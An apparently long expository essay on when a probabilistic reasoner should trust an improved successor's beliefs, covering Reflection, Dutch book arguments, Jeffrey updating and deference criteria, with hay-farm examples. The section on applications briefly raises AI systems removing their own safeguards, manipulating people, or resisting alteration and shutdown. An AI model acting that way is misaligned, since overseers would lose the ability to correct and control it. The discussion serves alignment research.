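# When a Probabilistic Reasoner Should Trust an Improved Successor

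## The problem of accepting a successor's probabilities

An agent that can change how it forms beliefs must decide whether a proposed change is an improvement, using only its present beliefs. The agent might be a program that can rewrite its own code, a program that builds another to continue its work, or a person deciding whether to rely on a machine's forecasts. In each case, the predecessor's present beliefs form a probability distribution P, and a possible successor's beliefs would form a different distribution Q. A trust criterion is a formal condition on P and Q under which the predecessor counts as trusting the successor.

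The problem does not arise in much of the standard theory of rational choice, which places the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game through a controller and can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging. Emmy lives inside her environment and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it, so she can alter herself and needs a way to be sure that she will do so only in ways that help. The same problem arises when an agent learns gradually, makes one large improvement to itself, or builds a powerful tool. In each case, the predecessor decides exactly which successor to make, even though the successor is far more intelligent.

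### Beliefs, expectations and choices

A probability distribution gives every possible state of affairs a number from 0 to 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. Suppose an agent runs a hay farm and is unsure about two things, whether the barometer is falling tonight and whether it will rain tomorrow. Its distribution P might be this:

| Barometer tonight | Rain tomorrow | Dry tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
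| Falling | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Steady | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Adding up the rain column gives P(rain) = 0.4. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing another is true. If we suppose the barometer is falling, only the top row remains, so P(rain | falling) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Similarly, P(rain | steady) = 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

The expectation of an uncertain quantity is its average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. If tomorrow has a 0.6 probability of being dry, and cutting the hay then is worth 100 in dry weather and −50 in rain, the expectation of cutting is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. Leaving the hay for another week is worth 20 whatever the weather. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much the agent wants each outcome, so it cuts the hay tomorrow.

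### How a successor can be better

The simplest kind of improved successor has more evidence. Let Q be the farm agent after it reads the barometer. Q will cut if the reading is steady, which P expects to be worth 75, and wait if it is falling, which is worth 20. Before the reading, P can average these (0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 20) and expect 53 from Q, against 40 from acting now. Q is just P conditioned on one more fact, and ordinary probability theory handles this case well.

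A successor can also do more computation on the same evidence. The thousandth decimal digit of the square root of 2 follows from what everyone already knows, yet an agent that has not worked it out may sensibly give each possible digit a probability of 0.1. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, though Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prefer the term "computational uncertainty". Classical probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it gives probability 1 to whatever follows from what the agent knows. Demski and colleagues say that for a real reasoner, some inferences are harder than others, and there is no sharp boundary between the known and the unknown.

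A successor, Q, may also have a better method. It might take the same barometer reading, spend the same time on it, and still arrive at different probabilities, perhaps because it no longer treats ten dry days as a sign of an eleventh. There may be no fact that P could condition on to arrive at Q's probabilities. This is probably the hardest kind of improvement for P to recognise, because better and worse methods both produce probabilities that differ from its own. Real upgrades are likely to combine several kinds of improvement.

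### The Vingean principle

P cannot check a smarter successor by working out in advance what it will think and judging whether that looks right. In *Vingean Reflection*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fallenstein and Soares (2015) argue that an agent must reason about its smarter successors in abstract terms, because an agent able to predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. They call this the Vingean principle. P could run the successor's whole calculation itself, but by the time it finished, it would have done all the thinking it meant to hand over.

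People rely on abstract knowledge of this kind. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations and justifiably concluded from this that it would play to win. The same reasoning applies to a single agent over a short time. A chess player who decides to think for another minute cannot know in advance what it will think, but it would not bother if it expected those thoughts to aim at losing.

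So for P, the phrase "Q's probability of rain, whatever it is" names an uncertain quantity, much like tomorrow's temperature. In the barometer case, P assigns probability 0.4 to Q(rain) being 0.75 and probability 0.6 to its being about 0.17, so P's expectation of Q(rain) is 0.4. P can also compute the probability of rain given that Q(rain) is 0.75. Several trust criteria use conditional probabilities of this form. In the proof-based work, Arbital states the same restraint as a rule about quantifiers: the predecessor may reason about "every action the successor takes", but may not name the action.

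Classical decision theory cannot distinguish knowing that a successor is rational from knowing what it will do. A classical reasoner is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every consequence of what it knows. As *Embedded Agency* points out, such a reasoner cannot know that its future self will act rationally without also knowing which optimal policy that self will follow. Fallenstein and Soares concluded that expected utility maximisation fails to reflect the Vingean principle, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced their work. They turned instead to agents that use formal proofs about their successors, though they doubted that real agents would ever act on proofs alone.

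It is less clear how much abstract knowledge the principle allows. For example, a reasoner might know how good its next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, which falls between ignorance and prediction. Demski and colleagues concede that an assumption behind one of their results requires this sort of knowledge, and they call it almost a violation of the principle.

### What trust could mean

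P might adopt the opinions of its successor, Q. If P learned that Q gives rain a probability of 0.75, it would move its own probability to 0.75, or at least towards it. P might instead let Q make the decisions, and never hear Q's opinions. Or P might have no wish to change Q. Demski and colleagues define trust in this last way: the trustor trusts the trustee when, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the trustee. They add that any claim of trust is relative to a particular set of possible modifications.

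Even in ordinary cases, P can have good reason to let a successor Q make a decision without adopting Q's probabilities. Suppose Q reads the barometer correctly but exaggerates, reporting a 0.95 probability of rain where the evidence supports 0.75, and 0.02 where it supports 0.17. P should not adopt those figures. But cutting the hay is better than waiting whenever the probability of rain is below about 0.53, and Q's reports are always on the same side of that threshold as the correct probabilities. P would therefore do well to let Q decide about the hay. It would do badly to let Q accept bets at long odds, so delegating one decision is much weaker than delegating all of them. P might also delegate the hay decision but still want to correct Q's exaggeration if it could. If the only possible modification were to overrule Q and cut the hay regardless, P would leave Q unmodified.

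The definition in terms of modification also depends on what counts as a modification. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modifying actions as a special class whose effects are certain. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update*, from January 2026, describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its own computation. This is closer to the situation of a physical machine, which can damage itself accidentally.

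### Refusing improvements and accepting corruption

A trust criterion can fail by leading an agent to reject a better successor. An agent that insisted on predicting each of its successor's answers would reject every successor worth having. In the hay example, rejecting the successor leaves the agent worse off by the difference between 53 and 40.

The opposite failure is to accept a worse successor. Suppose an installation fault makes the new agent read the barometer backwards. It cuts when the pressure is falling, for an expected −12.5, and waits when the pressure is steady, for an expected 20. P expects 7 from it overall, far below the 40 available without any successor. The agent's reports don't reveal the fault, because it gives the same two figures as the sound successor, just as confidently, but its figures are related to the weather differently. P's probability of rain is 0.75 given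 that the sound successor reports 0.75, but about 0.17 given that the reversed one does.

P does not need to be sure which successor it has. If the chance of a reversed reading is c, the expected value of handing over is 53 − 46c, which exceeds 40 when c is below about 0.28. So P can sensibly decide to trust a successor based on general information about how it works, without forecasting what it will report. The calculation is this straightforward only because P can list the ways Q might go wrong. It also relies on P's own table. If the barometer is actually worthless, P will approve of a successor that uses it, and the calculation will not reveal the mistake.

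### Where the question arises

Demski and colleagues describe four applications, which differ in who trusts whom. When one AI system must trust another, typically a later version of itself, the concern is stability. They argue that designers must give a system safeguards and also make sure it has no motive to remove them, whether by altering itself or by manipulating people. They say a property "tiles" if an agent has no motive to change it over time. Properties seldom tile alone, because an argument that one will persist relies on other features of the agent, which must persist too. The way the agent forms beliefs is plausibly one of these features. For example, a system might keep its rule against any action with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm but switch to a successor whose estimates of harm are all far too low, which would leave the rule with very little effect.

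In the more general agent-to-agent case, self-trust is used as a test of rationality. A decision theory that recommends replacing itself with another is in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by their effects, fails this test in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already either put money in a box or left it empty, based on its forecast of the agent's choice.

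If the predecessor is a human and the successor is an AI system, the question becomes when people can justifiably rely on the AI's decisions. Demski's page for MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a recent version of this question. It treats human scientific and philosophical progress as one reasoner with limited computing power and AI progress as a second, and the problem is to determine when the first should trust the second.

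In the remaining application, an AI system trusts humans. The aim is corrigibility, which means that when people come to alter the system or switch it off, it should have no wish to prevent, encourage or otherwise manipulate them. This application fits the predecessor-and-successor picture least well because the humans may be less capable than the system. A criterion that rests on Q's greater accuracy would then give the system little reason to let them intervene.

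Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and say that such theorems have a long way to go before they can provide significant practical advice.

### The assumption of shared goals

Most of the proposed criteria assume that P and Q share a utility function and differ only in their probabilities. Without that assumption, accuracy is no reason to delegate, since a successor that forecast the weather perfectly but preferred spoiled hay would cut on the wrong days. P could still learn from its probabilities, so shared goals matter less for adopting a successor's opinions than for letting it act.

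The assumption that a successor shares the agent's values is easiest to defend when the successor is the agent's own later self. *Embedded Agency* notes that building a separate agent raises the problem of loading the right values into it more directly, and treats learning goals as a problem distinct from trusting a smarter reasoner. In the project description *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says that one line of this research mainly concerns AI systems trusting AI systems with completely fixed values, and that researchers could solve it entirely without much insight into how humans can trust machines. Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system must therefore also determine what the system is trying to do, which most trust criteria don't address.

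### Four tests for a criterion

Even with goals held fixed, the proposals differ in what they require of the predecessor and the successor. The first difference is in what the predecessor must know about the successor. It might need a proof that Q's reasoning is sound, a record of Q's past forecasts, or only a general description of how Q works. The more knowledge a criterion requires, the closer it comes to requiring the prediction that the Vingean principle rules out.

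A modest successor is uncertain what its own probabilities are, or whether they are the ones to defer to. For example, the improved farm agent might give rain a probability of 0.75 while suspecting that its barometer sticks. Such doubt seems to be a virtue in a reasoner with limited self-knowledge, and a criterion that only a completely self-assured successor could meet would exclude many good ones.

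If the criterion is to cover every sentence, it must handle sentences about the successor's own probabilities, such as "Q gives this sentence a probability below one half." This sentence is false if Q gives it 0.5 or more and true if Q gives it less. A predecessor that learns Q's probability for the sentence therefore knows whether the sentence is true, and has no reason to adopt that probability.

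A rule for accepting a successor's probabilities may be safe for one handover but not for a long chain in which each successor has to approve the next. A one per cent chance of accepting a corrupted successor may look tolerable once, but over a hundred independent handovers it becomes a 63 per cent chance of at least one corruption. Chains that rely on proof avoid this accumulation of risk, but Löb's theorem limits how far a consistent reasoner can trust the proofs of another as strong as itself.

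## Adopting the successor's probabilities as one's own

The most direct way for P to trust Q is to take over Q's opinions on learning them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed this condition in 1984 under the name Reflection, a year after the statistician Michael Goldstein had defended a close relative of it. For any proposition A and any number x, Reflection requires that

P(A | Q(A) = x) = x.

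Under this principle, if the predecessor supposes that the successor's probability for A is x, the predecessor's probability for A is also x. Michael Rescorla's version, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, requires P to give "Q(A) = x" a probability above zero, since otherwise the conditional probability has no standard definition. Van Fraassen meant the principle for a person considering their own later opinions. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, consider principles of the same form for anything an agent might treat as an expert, including a better-informed person, the objective chances and the agent's own evidence. An agent might treat an improved successor as an expert too.

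On the hay farm, the successor that reads the barometer correctly satisfies Reflection about rain, but the one that exaggerates does not, because when it reports 0.95, P's probability of rain is only 0.75.

### An average that must come out right

Reflection has a consequence that P can check without hearing from Q at all. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(A) is the sum, over all the values x that Q(A) might take, of P(Q(A) = x) × P(A | Q(A) = x). Reflection lets us replace the second factor with x. What remains is the sum of P(Q(A) = x) × x, which is P's expectation of Q(A), so

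P(A) = E_P[Q(A)].

P's probability for A must equal the average of the probabilities it thinks Q might have. In the doctoral thesis *Partial belief and expert testimony*, the philosopher Briggs states Reflection as this identity. If an agent expects that tomorrow it will be more confident of rain than it is today, it should either become more confident now or distrust whatever will raise its confidence.

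The identity follows from Reflection but is much weaker. It does rule out some bad successors. The one with the reversed barometer reports 0.75 when the pressure is steady and 0.17 when it is falling, so P's expectation of its report is about 0.52, well above P's own 0.4. But the exaggerating successor nearly satisfies the identity, with an expected report of 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.392, although both of its figures are wrong. A successor can even satisfy the identity exactly while always favoring the wrong outcome. Suppose P gives heads a probability of 0.5, and Q will report 0.1 if the coin has landed heads and 0.9 if tails. P's expectation of Q's report is 0.5, yet a report of 0.9 should convince P that the coin landed tails.

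### The betting argument

Van Fraassen argued that an agent who violates Reflection is open to a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets made at different times that each look fair to the agent when offered but together guarantee a loss. Suppose P(A) = 0.4 and Q(A) is sure to be 0.6. Today the agent thinks $0.40 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, so it sells one to a bookmaker at that price. Tomorrow it thinks $0.60 is fair, so it buys the ticket back. It has then lost $0.20 and owes nothing more, whether or not A is true.

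The bookmaker doesn't need to know what Q will be. Suppose P(A) is 0.4, but under P, Q(A) is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, so its expected value is 0.7. The bookmaker buys a ticket on A from the agent for $0.40 and sells the agent, for $0.70, a certificate that will pay Q(A) dollars. Tomorrow the certificate pays $0.90 or $0.50, and the agent spends that amount to buy back the ticket, so it loses $0.30 either way.

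An agent can satisfy the expectation identity and still violate Reflection, and to exploit such an agent the bookmaker needs a slightly different set of bets. Suppose P gives a probability of 0.25 to Q(A) being 0.7, but P(A | Q(A) = 0.7) is only 0.5. The bookmaker buys a ticket on A from the agent for $0.50, on the understanding that they will cancel the sale unless Q(A) is 0.7. If it is 0.7, the agent buys the ticket back for $0.70. The bookmaker also sells the agent, for its fair price of $0.05, a promise to pay $0.20 if Q(A) is 0.7. The agent's gains and losses are then:

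| | Q(A) is 0.7 | Q(A) is anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Trades in the ticket on A | −0.20 | 0 |
| The promise | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The argument assumes that the agent will trade at P's prices today and at Q's prices tomorrow. It also assumes that the bookmaker knows nothing the agent doesn't, since losing money to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. Most of the criticism has focused on a third assumption, that the sure loss reveals a fault in the agent's present probabilities. A bookmaker can use the same trades against two people who disagree, buying a ticket from one at $0.40 and selling it to the other at $0.60. The pair loses $0.20, but neither person need be irrational. A predecessor and successor with shared goals are more like one agent than two, because the loss falls on something they both care about, but the trades still don't show which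 of them has the wrong price.

### Why it pays to let the successor choose

Reflection also has a consequence for decisions, which can be shown without a bookmaker. The argument assumes that Reflection covers Q's whole distribution, as Dorst and colleagues state it. Let ρ be one complete set of probabilities that Q might turn out to have. Reflection requires that P(· | Q = ρ) = ρ, meaning that, conditional on Q's probabilities being ρ, P assigns every proposition the same probability as ρ does.

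Suppose there are several options, P and Q share the same utilities, and Q will pick whichever option has the highest expected utility according to its own probabilities. Let b be the option that P would pick if it had to decide now. If Q = ρ, Q's pick has at least as much expected utility under ρ as b does. Conditional on Q = ρ, P's expectations are the same as ρ's, so P also expects at least as much from Q's pick as from b. Averaging over every ρ that P thinks possible, P expects at least as much from letting Q choose as from picking b now. It expects strictly more if there is any chance that Q will strictly prefer another option to b.

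For example, suppose an agent has P(rain) = 0.4 and thinks its successor's Q(rain) will be 0.8 with probability 1/3 or 0.2 with probability 2/3, which averages to 0.4 as it should. The agent can take a bet that wins 10 if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't. Under P, the bet's expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so an agent deciding alone declines and gets 0. The successor will accept if Q(rain) is 0.8, when the bet is worth 6, and decline if it is 0.2. Letting the successor choose is therefore worth 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 0 = 2. If Q(rain) could only be 0.45 or 0.35, the successor would decline in both cases, and letting it choose would be worth 0, the same as deciding alone.

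The proof assumes that consulting Q is free and that handing the decision to Q doesn't change the outcomes. If consulting Q costs more than 2, P should decline the bet without consulting Q.

Dorst and colleagues credit Brian Skyrms and Simon Huttegger with a converse result. If Q is certain of its own probabilities, P will be willing to let Q make every decision only if P satisfies Reflection. Suppose ρ gives A a probability of 0.7, but P's probability for A given Q = ρ is only 0.5. Someone offers a $1 ticket on A for $0.60, with a full refund unless Q = ρ. If Q's probabilities are ρ, Q knows this and buys the ticket. P values the ticket at $0.50 in that case and would rather Q didn't buy it. If Q has any other probabilities, the offer makes no difference. So P would not hand over this decision. The argument relies on Q knowing that its probabilities are ρ, so it does not extend to modest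 successors.

### Changes that an agent can foresee and should not trust

Rescorla reports that most philosophers find Reflection implausible, because it is easy to think of later opinions that nobody should adopt in advance. David Christensen's example is a drug that makes people sure they can fly. Someone who has just taken it, and knows what it does, expects to be almost certain within the hour that they can fly, so Reflection would require them to be almost certain now. A bookmaker could exploit them by buying from them, for one cent, a ticket that pays a dollar if they can fly, and selling it back for 99 cents once the drug takes effect. But the only thing wrong with this person is the opinion they will have then, so the example is an objection to the premise that the loss reveals a fault in P.

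William Talbott's example is ordinary forgetting. Someone who ate spaghetti this evening is practically certain of it. In a year they will have forgotten, and they will give spaghetti on this date a probability of perhaps 0.1, because they eat it about one night in ten. They would buy a ticket at $0.99 today and sell it for $0.10 next year. Q is reasonable here too, since 0.1 is a sensible estimate for someone who can't remember. Talbott's example is therefore a stronger objection to the same premise than the drug example, because it suggests that a foreseeable loss may come from limited memory alone, without irrationality at any time.

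Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, describes cases in which an agent's evidence gets worse over time, sometimes without the agent losing any of it. In one case, Fission Gamble, you and your friend Pedro fall asleep, and an experimenter tosses a coin with a 0.99 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, you wake in one of 100 identical rooms, and a machine turns Pedro into 99 copies who wake in the others. If it lands tails, Pedro gets one room and the 99 copies are of you. Before falling asleep, you should give heads a probability of 0.99. When you wake, you know that you are in one of the rooms and aren't a Pedro. If you treat yourself as equally likely to be any of the 100 people, the chance of not being a Pedro is 0.01 given heads and 0.99 given tails. This exactly cancels the coin's bias, so your evidence supports heads only to degree 0.5. You could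 have predicted this drop before falling asleep.

In a simpler case, the bookmaker is certain to profit. You are building a perfect duplicate of your body and its surroundings. On Monday you know that you are the original, and you pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if you once went to school. By Saturday the duplicate exists and you can't tell from your evidence which of the two you are, so you sell the ticket back for $0.60.

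Someone who thinks beliefs should always fit one's present evidence could treat these cases as another objection to the betting argument's last premise. On that view, each opinion fits the evidence available at the time, so the loss reveals no fault in either. Schwarz instead keeps the premise and gives up the rule that beliefs must fit present evidence. He says you should still give heads a probability of 0.99 on waking, because you have learned nothing that you would previously have considered relevant to the coin. His version of the premise concerns losses that an agent knowingly incurs and could have avoided, which seems to me the right way to distinguish his cases from Talbott's.

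Someone who wakes in one of the 100 rooms can keep the opinion they fell asleep with, but nobody can decide to remember every dinner.

Schwarz's Three Chests example has features of both. A treasure is in a red, green or blue chest, with equal probability. You look in the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you see the treasure, an experimenter replaces that memory overnight with an impression of an empty chest. If only genuine memories count as evidence, your probability for blue by Wednesday should be close to 1 when the treasure is there and 1/2 when it isn't. On Sunday your expectation of that probability is 2/3, although your probability for blue is only 1/3. Schwarz recommends staying at 1/3 for each chest, since your beliefs on Wednesday cannot depend on what you saw. That policy satisfies the expectation identity on Sunday. But if you see the treasure in the red chest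 on Monday, you can foresee that your later self will give red only 1/3, and you shouldn't defer to it.

An agent that tolerates predictable changes of this kind can also give itself opinions it would like to have. Schwarz imagines someone with a worrying lump in the neck who has 100 copies of themselves made, all with harmless cysts, and then reasons that they are probably one of the copies. An agent that builds its own successor can do this more easily by building one that will be confident of good news. The expectation identity rules out trusting such a successor.

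### When Reflection is the right response

The drug and the forgotten dinner are counterexamples to the claim that every rational agent must satisfy Reflection towards every later self. They are weaker objections to using Reflection as a criterion for trust. P does not satisfy Reflection towards the drugged successor, so the criterion correctly implies that P does not trust it. Dorst and colleagues note that several philosophers, including Skyrms and Huttegger, have used Reflection in a similar way, to specify when a change of opinion counts as a genuine learning experience. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads van Fraassen's original principle as being about learning, or favourable changes in general. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to the critics that most of their examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he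 heard the Sirens. Van Fraassen then defended Reflection without relying on bets.

P still needs a way to recognise a favourable change. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009) proposes Qualified Reflection, the principle that an agent should obey Reflection only if it is certain that it will conditionalize on veridical evidence. An agent does this when its new probabilities are its old ones conditional on something true. Briggs derives the principle from the probability calculus and a few idealising assumptions.

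A simple version of the derivation assumes P is certain that Q will learn which of several mutually exclusive propositions is true, and that Q(A) will then be P's probability for A conditional on that proposition. Q(A) will equal x exactly when the true proposition is one of those that give A a probability of x. Conditional on Q(A) = x, P's probability for A is an average of numbers that all equal x, so it is x. The sound barometer successor satisfies the assumption, but the drug and the forgetting do not, because neither works by adding a truth to what the agent already knew.

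Briggs also argues that the betting argument misleads because some Dutch books reveal incoherence, while others reveal only self-doubt, where an agent's opinions are coherent but it doesn't expect its later opinions to be good. A "suppositional test" is meant to tell these apart. It classes violations of conditionalization as incoherence and violations of Reflection as possible self-doubt. Anna Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, objects that the test is too strict about coherence and classes some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. If she is right, philosophers still lack a good reason for accepting the betting argument for conditionalization while rejecting the one for Reflection. The dispute has continued in van Fraassen's *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023), which comments on Rescorla's attempt to weaken the assumptions about sure loss and self-knowledge. A predecessor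 choosing a successor can largely ignore the dispute, since the derivation of Qualified Reflection involves no bets.

The harder problem is that, as Briggs concedes, agents in all but the most ideal circumstances will have reason to suspect that they will sometimes fail to conditionalize. Briggs therefore adds Distorted Reflection, a principle that approximates Reflection for agents who are not quite certain of meeting the condition. To illustrate the general idea, suppose P thinks there is a 0.1 chance that some fault has made Q's reports worthless, and that the report itself gives no hint of this. On learning that Q(rain) is 0.8, P should raise its probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. To make this adjustment, P needs to know how likely the fault is and what it would do to Q's reports.

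Even a successor that conditionalizes perfectly is limited to the possibilities that P considered. Suppose P is certain that a coin has either a 1/3 or a 2/3 chance of landing heads, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, but the coin is actually fair. Each time the numbers of heads and tails become equal, the successor returns to 1/2 for each hypothesis, and the next toss moves it to 2/3 for one of them. With a fair coin this happens infinitely often, so the successor's probabilities never converge. P satisfies Reflection towards it throughout, because P is certain that the coin isn't fair.

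### Successors that change their minds by thinking

Qualified Reflection applies to a successor that has observed more, but not to one that has only thought for longer. Reflection still makes sense in the second case. If P gives a probability of 0.1 to the thousandth digit of the square root of 2 being 7, and Q will work out the digit correctly, then P expects Q's probability to be 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.1, as Reflection requires. But Briggs's derivation requires P to have well-defined probabilities conditional on everything Q might learn. When Q reconsiders an argument or finds a better way of looking at a problem, there may be no proposition that P could have conditioned on in advance. P can then still satisfy Reflection, but it can't prove that it should.

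The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory of probability with room for such changes, though his own examples concerned uncertain observation. In the standard theory, learning makes some proposition certain, and Jeffrey doubted that observation ever has to do this. Suppose the farm agent glances at the barometer in poor light and becomes 0.7 confident that it is falling. There may be nothing that it is now certain of which would account for the 0.7. If the glance hasn't changed its view of how rain depends on the barometer, its new probability of rain is

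Q(rain) = 0.7 × P(rain | falling) + 0.3 × P(rain | steady) = 0.575.

This is Jeffrey updating. When the agent becomes certain that the barometer is falling, the first weight is 1 and the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

The expectation identity limits what P can expect from the glance. Suppose the glance can leave P with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2 that the barometer is falling. P must then give the 0.7 result a probability of 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is P's present probability that the barometer is falling. The two possible probabilities of rain, 0.575 and about 0.283, also average to 0.4 with the same weights. If P gave the 0.7 result a probability above 0.4, it would be expecting its eyes to mislead it.

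Jeffrey considered his rule only one permissible way to change one's mind. On his wider view, which he called radical probabilism, a rational change of opinion need not follow any rule the agent could state beforehand. The usual betting argument for conditionalization requires a bookmaker who knows how the agent will update. If the agent doesn't know this itself, the bookmaker has an unfair advantage, so profiting from the bets doesn't show that the agent is irrational. A single change can therefore take almost any form, but it cannot raise a probability from zero.

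The agent's opinions over time are still constrained. The expectation identity holds, because the bookmaker with the certificate needs to know only what the agent expects, not how it will update. Demski, who came to Jeffrey's view through logical uncertainty, argues that a rational agent's opinions must also converge. If its probability for A kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever, a bookmaker could buy a ticket at each low point, sell it back at each high point, and make at least $0.20 each time.

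These constraints do not require an agent to accept whatever it comes to believe next. Demski imagines an agent considering a psychedelic pill that would alter its beliefs arbitrarily. The agent trusts the sequence of opinions it would form by thinking for longer, and expects each later stage to be an improvement. The pill would interrupt that sequence and start another. In Demski's account, the agent trusts only the outputs of a "virtuous epistemic process", and does not trust a disruption without some special reason.

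An agent can also trust another reasoner in this way. P might defer to Q whenever both have had equal time to think, or regardless of how long P has thought. But two reasoners can each satisfy all the constraints without trusting each other. Upgrading to a better method of reasoning means switching from one reasoner to another. If P stopped after three steps and Q took over at its own fourth step, the combined sequence might be as disruptive by P's standards as the pill, even though neither reasoner was flawed.

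When a reader asked how the restriction to virtuous processes follows from the axioms, Demski conceded that it doesn't. He said it was what he saw as the sensible interpretation of them, and that the idea needed more development. So the axioms leave open what makes a process virtuous. An agent could satisfy them with standards loose enough to trust the pill, or strict enough to reject every successor. The axioms also provide no way to separate corrupting influences from useful ones, and a good process must admit many outside influences, because people improve their opinions by talking, reading and observing. Demski adds that people have no clean specification of their own thinking. They expect that doing philosophy will lead them to better conclusions, but can't say exactly which ways of continuing would count as doing it well. A predecessor needs a trust criterion to determine whether a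 successor continues its thinking or disrupts it, but radical probabilism requires it to know this already.

### Reflection and the four tests

P can satisfy Reflection without predicting any of Q's reports, so the criterion is compatible with the Vingean principle. But P must know a great deal about how those reports relate to the facts. For every proposition and every probability Q might assign it, P must assign the same probability, conditional on Q's doing so. Knowing that Q will conditionalize on true evidence is enough to meet this requirement in every case. If Q has only thought for longer, P needs some other reason to trust Q's probabilities.

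A modest successor cannot satisfy the criterion. Given that Q's probabilities are ρ, P assigns probability 1 to their being ρ, but a modest ρ assigns this a probability below 1, so P cannot agree with ρ about everything. Reflection also fails for some sentences about Q's own probabilities, such as "Q gives this sentence a probability below one half."

Long chains are less of a problem, at least in the ideal case. Let R be Q's successor, and suppose P satisfies Reflection towards Q and is certain that Q satisfies it towards R. For any distribution ρ that R might have, Q's probability that A is true and R = ρ must be ρ(A) × Q(R = ρ). By the expectation identity, P's probability that both hold is its expectation of Q's probability, which is ρ(A) × P(R = ρ). Dividing by P(R = ρ) gives P(A | R = ρ) = ρ(A), so P satisfies Reflection towards R as well. Repeating the argument extends the result to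 any number of successors.

Small doubts about each handover still accumulate. The earlier chain of 100 handovers had a 63 per cent chance of at least one corruption. If a corrupted chain's reports are worthless but look the same as sound ones, and the last successor gives rain a probability of 0.9, P should raise its own probability from 0.4 to only about 0.58.

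## Letting the successor make the decisions

P can rely on Q without agreeing with it. A farmer who cannot follow a vet's reasoning may still want the vet to choose the treatment. Dorst and colleagues build on this idea with a criterion called Value, under which P trusts Q if, for every decision, P would rather let Q choose than choose for itself. They designed it for experts who doubt their own expertise, a case Reflection cannot handle.

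### Successors that doubt themselves

Let Q be the successor's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be, and let Q_a be the distribution the successor has if a is the true state of affairs. Q_a is modest if it assigns a probability below 1 to Q being Q_a. A modest successor may know exactly what its own probabilities are and doubt only whether they are Q, the probabilities worth deferring to.

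Dorst, in *Evidence*, argues that a good reasoner must sometimes be modest. Suppose you and a colleague look at pictures of two spoons and have the same evidence about which is longer. You are 0.7 confident that the top one is longer, which is what the evidence supports, and then learn that your colleague is less confident. If you had been certain that the evidence supported 0.7, you could conclude that your colleague had misjudged it and ignore the disagreement. If you think the disagreement should lower your confidence at all, you should not have been certain. Some philosophers would accept ignoring the colleague, but it would be alarming to build a successor that dismissed every conflicting answer from an equally good reasoner.

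Another of Dorst's examples shows how self-doubt conflicts with Reflection. Either you or Imani is the expert on some subject. Imani is certain that she is, and you give that a probability of 0.5. Suppose you learn that the expert, whoever it is, gives a probability of 0.5 to Imani being the expert. Reflection then requires your probability to be 0.5. But Imani's probability is 1, so you must be the expert, and your probability that she is should be 0.

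This conflict arises with any modest successor, because if P supposes that Q is Q_a, P is then certain that Q is Q_a, while a modest Q_a doubts it. P can therefore satisfy Reflection only if it is certain that its successor is not modest.

### New Reflection and the anti-expert

When P supposes that Q is ρ, it uses a piece of information that ρ itself may lack. In 1994, Ned Hall and David Lewis, who were working on objective chance, proposed giving ρ the same information before deferring to it. The resulting principle, New Reflection, requires that

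P(A | Q = ρ) = ρ(A | Q = ρ).

In the Imani case, you would ask what your opinion would be if you learned that you were the expert. You would then correctly give Imani a probability of 0.

Dorst and colleagues agree that P must satisfy New Reflection if it trusts Q, but they show that P can also satisfy the principle when Q is reliably wrong. Suppose there are only two possibilities, a and b, and P gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows two successors that P might consider.

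| | Q(a) if a is true | Q(a) if b is true |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-expert | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Modest expert | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The anti-expert gives a probability of 0.8 to whichever possibility is false, yet P satisfies New Reflection towards it. The successor's distribution is Q_a only if a is true, so P is certain of a given Q = Q_a, and Q_a would also be certain of a if it learned that Q = Q_a. New Reflection compares P with a successor that has learned which distribution is Q, and here that information reveals which possibility is true. The principle therefore places almost no constraint on the opinions the successor will actually use. P also satisfies the expectation identity, because its expectation of Q(a) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as P(a).

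The fault becomes obvious when the anti-expert has to act. Suppose it must bet on a or b, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. It always bets on the false possibility and loses 1, whereas P would expect 0 from either bet.

### Preferring the successor's choices

To define Value, Dorst and colleagues treat an option as anything that has a definite payoff in each possible world, measured in P's utilities. A decision is a finite list of options, from which Q picks one with the highest expected payoff under its own probabilities. P values Q if, for every decision, P expects at least as high a payoff from Q's pick as from any single option on the list.

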